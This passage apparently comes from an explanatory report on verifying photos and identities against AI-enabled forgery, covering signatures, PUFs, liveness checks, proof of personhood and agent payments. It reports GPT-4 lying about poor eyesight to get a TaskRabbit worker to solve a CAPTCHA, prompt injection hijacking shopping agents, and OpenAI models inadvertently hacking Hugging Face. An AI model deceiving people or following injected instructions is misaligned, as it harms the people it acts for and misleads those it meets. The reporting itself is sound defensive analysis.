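A determined attacker may also extract the key. In 2024 NinjaLab, a security research company, recovered secret keys from a widely used family of security chips made by Infineon. Gizmodo reported that the attack required physical access to the device, special skills and about $10,000 of equipment. Chips of this type are also in electronic passports, but NinjaLab hadn't tested any. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, German officials said their country's documents don't use the vulnerable combination of chip and software. Even if some passports were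 vulnerable, an attacker would have to take each one apart in a laboratory, whereas a template for a fake photograph works for any number of victims.

### Objects that are hard to copy

A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses random variations from manufacturing in place of a stored key. MIT researchers described the first one in 2002, a small token of glass spheres set at random in clear epoxy. A laser shining through it produces a speckled pattern that depends on the position of every sphere and the angle of the laser. The spheres hold about a trillion bits of information, according to MIT News. Pappu, in *Physical One-Way Functions*, argued that such tokens are cheap to make and prohibitively difficult to duplicate. The verifier records the patterns for many angles before handing out the token, then later picks one of those angles at random and checks that the token produces the recorded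 pattern.

Chip makers use tiny differences between circuits in the same way. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026) surveys two broad kinds of chip. One uses the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in its memory when the power comes on. The pattern is nearly the same every time, so the chip can turn it into a secret key instead of storing one. The other accepts many challenges and returns a different answer to each. Both have to tolerate some bits changing with heat, ageing and voltage.

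Machine learning has badly weakened the security of physical unclonable functions (PUFs) that answer many challenges. In the simplest designs, each answer depends on the sum of a few dozen small delays in the circuit. By 2010 researchers had shown that software could learn to predict new answers after seeing enough old ones. Designers made the circuits more complicated, and attackers learned to predict those too. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) concludes that attacks have consistently outpaced case-by-case improvements. An object that can't be physically copied can still be easy to imitate if its answers follow a pattern that a model can learn.

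Chips that use their memory pattern only to make a key reveal no such answers, but a laboratory did make a working physical copy of one memory pattern in 2013. The verifier also has to control the device that reads the token. If a person holds a glass token up to a webcam, the bank receives only a picture of a speckled pattern and has to judge whether the picture is real.

### Records in other people's hands

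Most viral clips come with no key, token or timestamp. An investigator can still compare them with records the forger didn't make, though each kind of record has its own limits.

Footage from other cameras is the hardest check for a forger to pass, because several views of one event have to agree in three dimensions. Sound also gives a check on distance. It travels about 340 metres a second, so a phone that records a bang two seconds after the flash was roughly 680 metres away. A second phone that records a four-second gap was twice as far away, and both distances must fit where the people filming say they stood.

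Satellites can show that a building was standing one week and gone the next. But they pass at fixed times, clouds can hide the ground, and many images are too coarse to show a person. Weather stations record rain, wind and cloud, so their records can expose a clip that shows sunshine on an afternoon when it rained. A careful forger will look up the weather, though, so a match is only weak evidence that the clip is real. Witnesses may be mistaken or afraid, but an investigator can ask them questions that they didn't expect.

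In 2018, BBC Africa Eye used several of these records to authenticate a video that Cameroon's government had dismissed as fake news. The clip, which spread that July, showed soldiers leading away two women and two small children and shooting them. The investigators matched the line of the mountains in the background to a place in the far north of Cameroon. Changes to buildings in satellite pictures put the killings between November 2014 and February 2016. A footpath in the clip appears only in the dry season, from January to April. The soldiers' shadows narrowed the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015.

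The footpath helped settle the date. The sun follows almost the same track across the sky in September as in late March, so the shadows alone would have left two possible dates in the year. The government, which had called the video fake, announced the arrest of seven soldiers, and a military court later sentenced four of them to ten years in prison.

A forger today could use satellite pictures to work out the shadows, then generate a video that fits both. Agreement with a record is much stronger evidence if the forger couldn't have seen it. If an eyewitness timestamps a clip at noon, and a satellite company releases a picture the next day that shows the same three burnt vehicles in the same places, a forger would have needed to know where the vehicles were before the picture came out.

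People can also easily mistake confirming an event for confirming the clip, which was the risk with the fake video from Riyadh. The matching details must appear in the clip but not in the news reports.

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose a false story has a 10% chance of fitting any one source by luck. If three sources are independent, the chance that it fits all three is 1 in 1,000. If all three took their information from the same anonymous post, the chance is still 10%, and an investigator who counts them separately will underestimate it by a factor of 100. Three news sites that embed the same clip count as one source, and so do three accounts run by one person.

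The gang in the Polish bank card case, like the false lawyers in the American indictment, supplied its own confirmation. It sent victims a text message vouching for the supposed bank employee on the phone. Ratajczak advises people to hang up and call the bank.

### Meeting in person

Someone who meets a colleague face to face doesn't have to trust a camera, a network or a file. Chandran and colleagues give the example of a bank teller, whom customers trust because she is standing behind the bank's window, not because she shows them credentials. An impostor would have to get into the building and risk arrest again for every victim, and a generative model that can imitate a thousand faces an hour doesn't make that any easier.

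The check is much weaker between strangers. A clerk who has never met the customer has to rely on the document, so a good forgery can also work at the counter unless the clerk reads the chip. Clerks can also get tired or take bribes. Still, a clerk can feel the card, tilt it under the light and watch the person's hands, which a remote service can't do itself.

The main drawback of branch visits is their cost. If each visit takes 20 minutes of staff time at $45 an hour, it costs $15. For the bank described earlier, with a million applicants and 1,000 attackers, seeing everyone would cost $15 million. If a remote check that accepts 1.7% of attacks and rejects 0.5% of genuine customers has already stopped 983 of the attackers, the visits would catch at most the other 17, at nearly $900,000 each. Inviting only the roughly 6,000 people whom the remote check rejected would cost about $90,000 and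 would clear most of the genuine customers among them.

Large payments are different because they are few and a single fraudulent one can be ruinous. Before sending US$26 million, Arup's employee in Hong Kong could have called a trusted colleague in the British office, using a number from the company directory, and asked them to check with the finance chief in person.

The $15 also leaves out the burden on customers. A person three hours from the nearest branch loses a day's work, and someone too ill to travel can't come at all. American identity guidelines require an on-site session with a trained agent only for the highest of their three assurance levels, so most people's accounts rely on the remote checks.

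## What changes when the attacker is an AI agent?

An AI agent is a model that can use software tools and act on the results, so it can pursue a goal for hours or days, while an image generator only produces a picture. An agent trying to open a bank account in somebody else's name doesn't need a perfect fake face. It can look for a flaw in the bank's app, try the same stolen identity at 40 other banks, or pay a person to sit in front of the camera.

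AI can already work on a problem for days. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on a digital signature scheme after about 60 hours of research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. There is also public evidence of AI finding flaws in phones and of people renting out their identities. But an agent that combines all these steps to attack a bank or a newspaper without human help is still mostly a forecast.

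### Flaws in phones, cameras and servers

*24 Sicherheitslücken in Android* (2026) reported in September that researchers had used an open-source AI agent from GitHub's security lab to find 24 flaws in Android. The security company Xint took three hours, without source code, to find a flaw that lets any app switch off a Pixel phone, according to *Any Android App Can Shut Down the Phone* (Martin, 2026). That flaw is a nuisance and doesn't help forge photos. But Google found that flaws discovered with AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run software on someone else's machine, according to *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026).

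A security patch can also help an attacker, because comparing the old software with the new shows roughly where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google found an AI tool built to turn security patches into attacks. Such tools give people who update late less time before an attack on their phone becomes available.

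Installing updates quickly protects a bank's customers but does little against someone who wants a phone to sign fake photographs, because the forger owns the phone and can leave the patch off. To stop this, Google could refuse to certify keys on phones with old software, since the phone's attestation report includes its patch level. Honest owners who were slow to update would then also lose the ability to sign photographs.

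Refusing old software works only if a patch exists. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, claimed in August that ways to take full control of Android phones were appearing faster than Google could patch them, partly because of language models, and that some worked on fully updated Pixels. New attacks can still be worth a lot of money. Contestants at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, earned $560,000 in October for attacks on the Pixel 10 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). The contest isn't evidence about AI, but it helps to explain why published attacks matter, since a forger can use one for free until Google fixes the flaw.

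Dedicated cameras get fewer software fixes than phones. Google fixed 110 flaws in its September 2026 update for Pixel phones, according to Kaspersky's *110 vulnerabilities fixed in Google Pixel devices* (2026), while owners of Nikon's Z6III waited more than 13 months between firmware 2.00 and 2.01. Verification servers are the easiest to fix because the operator can make one repair for every user, but a flaw in a server exposes every user until it is fixed.

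Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks are worse than the record so far. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for such attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Some signatories of the letter sell both the AI and the defences, so readers may want to discount its warning a little. OpenAI did act on the warning, though. It initially limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

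### Can AI break the signatures themselves?

Forging a digital signature without the key requires solving a mathematical problem that is too hard for any current computer. That protection lasts only as long as the problem stays hard, and AI is getting better at mathematics.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, are withholding their methods, and haven't named the affected algorithms. They wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now intend to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027,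 instead of several years from now.

Britain's NCSC had already confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that it was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse also declined to name the algorithms. He expected the threat to remain a matter for national security agencies rather than criminals, and the NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems.

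On the same day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing research that Anthropic had reported. This was probably Anthropic's separate papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main new standards. NIST still asked organisations to move to the new standards faster, starting with their riskiest systems.

Outsiders have tried to guess the affected algorithms from the advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and for a family of signatures that includes Ed25519. Many current signatures rely on a hard mathematical problem defined on an elliptic curve, and the number in the curve's name is its size in bits. Valsorda concluded that the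 common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA had already specified P-384 and long RSA keys in earlier guidance, so the new advice would include them with or without a new attack. Hurst's objection is reasonable, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. The answer matters for signed photographs because version 2.3 of the C2PA specification allows both of the 256-bit options that Valsorda suspects.

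| Signature type | Does C2PA 2.3 allow it? | Public position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on the 256-bit curve P-256 | Yes | Valsorda suspects a weakness, with no official confirmation |
| Ed25519, also on a 256-bit curve | Yes | The same |
| ECDSA on P-384 or P-521 | Yes | The NSA accepts P-384 as a stopgap |
| RSA with at least 2,048 bits | Yes | The NSA accepts 3,072 bits as a stopgap, and 2,048 for some older systems |
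| RSA with 1,024 bits | No | Weakened by public results in autumn 2026 |
| ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard | No | NIST remains confident in it |

The results on 1,024-bit RSA are easier to judge because the researchers announced what they had attacked. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can sign as the owner. The public record for doing this had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), two engineers using AI coding agents raised it to 862 bits on 3 September and 896 on 19 September. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the later record, said that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

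In November Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two more weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk. C2PA requires RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, so these results don't affect its signatures.

### Replacing a broken signature

If somebody learned to break one of the signature algorithms that C2PA allows, they could calculate a camera's private key from the public key in the certificate attached to every signed picture. They would not need to touch the camera, so the secure chip that protects the key from theft would not help. The Pixel uses a new key for each picture, but that would not help either if the forger could calculate the certificate authority's key and certify any number of fake cameras.

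A camera maker can't solve this alone by switching to ML-DSA. C2PA requires validators to reject any signature made with an algorithm that isn't on its lists, so pictures signed with ML-DSA would fail validation until C2PA changed the specification and validators implemented the change. Apple avoids this problem because it runs its own system, which already uses ML-DSA alongside RSA.

C2PA allows a certificate authority to be retired: a validator can store an end date for the authority and reject signatures with a later timestamp. If a file has no timestamp, the validator uses the current date, so genuine older pictures without one would fail too. C2PA also keeps a list, currently empty, of algorithms that validators accept on existing files but signers can no longer use. Putting a broken algorithm on that list would be unsafe, because a forger could present a new fake as an old file. A trusted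 timestamp can distinguish new files from old ones only if the time-stamping service's own signatures are still secure.

A photo archive could protect its genuine files now by having them stamped again by a time-stamping service that uses post-quantum signatures. It could also publish their hashes where nobody can change them unnoticed. Surety, a time-stamping company, began printing hashes in the *New York Times* in 1995, and these can be checked against a library's copy of the newspaper without relying on a signature.

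Old certificates are slow to disappear. Hurst points out that software that trusts a new certificate authority is still exposed while it also trusts the old one. He gives the example of DNSSEC, a system of signatures for the internet's address book. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and NIST can still find federal domains without it. Cameras could be slower still, since a photographer may keep one for a decade. Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors how to change a device's algorithm, so they can choose another product if the change requires a new circuit board. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) makes a related case for being able to swap algorithms easily.

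About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse. This encryption keeps messages private in transit but doesn't secure signatures, and Valsorda writes that post-quantum certificates are much less widely available.

In July, Claude attacked HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a future post-quantum standard. The attack significantly weakens HAWK but affects no system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that this was the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing replacements. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptography relies on at once. In that case, a signed photograph would prove very little.

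### Cheap attempts and willing people

Agents can also weaken live checks by making many attempts. Suppose a product lets through 1.7% of injected fakes, the same rate at which the best passive system in RIVR, the US government test, accepted masks and screens. If attempts are independent, 40 tries give an attacker about an even chance of getting in. A bank can block an applicant after three failures, but if an agent applies to 40 banks, each sees only one failed selfie, which looks like a customer in a dim room. The banks could look for the pattern by sharing the faces of people they have turned away, but many of those people are honest. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a fake that fails once will often fail again for the same reason unless the agent changes it.

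At that rate, an attacker who pays $1 per attempt would spend about $59 per success. A detector ten times better would raise that to nearly $600. But if someone will pass the check with their own face for $50, the attacker will hire that person instead. However good a liveness check is, it can't add more to an attacker's costs than a willing person charges.

Some people willingly let others use their identities. In late 2024 the liveness vendor iProov reported that a group in Latin America had collected identity documents with matching face images, apparently from people who had sold them willingly. iProov has a commercial interest in the problem, so criminal cases in the United States are better evidence. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man, got remote software jobs at 13 American companies and let someone in China do much of the work. At one video interview Vong showed his own driving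 licence and passport. The companies paid more than $970,000 in salary, and a court sentenced Vong to 15 months in prison in December 2025.

No test of the picture would have helped that interviewer, because the face and documents were genuine and the man was present. He would have passed a passport scan, a pulse check and a meeting in person.

In a related case, Christina Chapman kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that workers linked to North Korea could use them from abroad. The scheme deceived more than 300 American companies and brought in about $17 million. Because the laptops were where the employers expected, the scheme worked much like the relay attacks on bank cards, with a person in place of the radio link.

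Both cases involved human organisers. There is less evidence that AI agents can recruit people themselves. During safety tests in 2023, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the errands website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by falsely claiming to have poor eyesight. The researchers had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents book people for tasks in the physical world. A *Wired* reporter who signed up found little work there beyond promoting AI start-ups, so a large market of agents hiring stand-ins is still a forecast.

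Paid stand-ins risk being found by prosecutors because, unlike a deepfake, they leave a real person's face and name with the verifier.

### Proof of personhood

Another response is to let each person have only one account. Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a distinct human being, without necessarily showing which one. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) require that the issuer give each person at most one credential and that websites be unable to use it to track that person across sites.

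World, a project Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, does this with a metal sphere called the Orb. It photographs a person's irises, checks that the person is alive, and compares a numerical code for the irises with the codes of everyone already registered. If the code is new, the person receives a World ID on their phone. The phone can prove to a website that its owner is registered without revealing who they are, and the website can tell if the same ID signs up twice.

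World uses irises because it compares each newcomer with everyone already registered. Suppose 20 million people have registered and the system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, which would be a respectable rate for face recognition. Each newcomer would match about 20 strangers, and the system would turn almost everybody away. At one false match in a trillion comparisons, it would wrongly turn away about one newcomer in 50,000.

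The Orb doesn't stop people from selling their ID afterwards. In 2023 the project, then called Worldcoin, acknowledged that buyers were paying people to register and hand over their credentials. World later added a check in which the phone compares the user's face with the picture the Orb took. This makes an outright sale harder, but a buyer can still pay the owner to pass the face check, and the check has all the problems of liveness detection on a phone.

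Scarcity is the better argument for such schemes. A person who sells a World ID has sold the only one they can get, so an agent needs 10,000 willing people to open 10,000 accounts. This seriously hinders a network of bots but barely hinders a fraudster who needs one account for a €95 million transfer. Such schemes can also harm the poorest people who take part. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred World from paying for iris scans because it thought the money could interfere with free consent.

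### When the customer sends an agent

Banks and shops have long treated a customer's presence at the keyboard as evidence that the customer approved the purchase. That inference fails when customers send software to act for them, because the honest customer is then absent too.

The same thing has started to happen on video. In May 2025 the chief executives of Klarna, a payments company, and Zoom both used AI avatars of themselves to present quarterly results. A perfect deepfake detector would have flagged both, though neither was a fraud. An accountant who learns that the face on a call is synthetic still has to find out whether the chief executive sent the avatar.

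Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a user should have the user's permissions. If shops accept that argument, they can no longer treat signs of automation, such as perfectly regular typing, as evidence of fraud.

A signed instruction is a better basis for consent than the customer's presence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, calls this instruction a mandate. A customer who will be away might sign one that lets an agent spend up to $300 on running shoes before 20 December. A customer who is present at checkout signs the exact basket and price instead. The shop checks the signature and the limits, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program clicked the button.

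Mandates also limit the damage when an agent goes wrong. Text hidden on a web page can trick an agent into following a stranger's instructions, an attack called prompt injection. An agent with a $300 mandate for shoes can lose at most $300, whereas one with its owner's password can lose everything in the account.

A mandate's value as evidence depends on how it was signed, though. If the phone asks for a fingerprint, the signature is evidence that the phone's owner approved the words on the screen, assuming nobody had tampered with the phone. It isn't evidence that the owner understood those words or hadn't been lied to. Arup's employee in Hong Kong was real, present and willing, and would presumably have signed a mandate.

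### What defenders can do with agents

Defenders can use the same tools, with some advantages. A phone maker has the source code and can run an agent over it before release, while an attacker often has only the finished product. The companies that signed the August letter wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Researchers rather than thieves found the 24 Android flaws, for example. Anthropic similarly argues for testing its models on cryptography because early discovery gives defenders time to act.

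This advantage is strongest for software that somebody still maintains. It is much weaker for a camera whose maker has stopped issuing updates, and a flaw in the chip may be impossible to fix. So AI may well make next year's phones harder to hack and current phones easier to hack.

Agents can also watch for misuse around the clock. The July incident in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why speed matters. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. For signed photographs, an agent might notice one phone requesting thousands of certificates in a night and suspend it within minutes. Google's privacy rules for the Pixel would make this harder.

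Fast suspension causes errors of its own. If an agent reviews five million signed pictures a day and wrongly suspends one in 100,000, it cancels 50 genuine pictures a day, and one of them may be the only photograph of an event. A person should probably review those cases, though that would slow suspension somewhat. Suspension also has no effect when the validator doesn't check for it, as happened after the Nikon forgeries.
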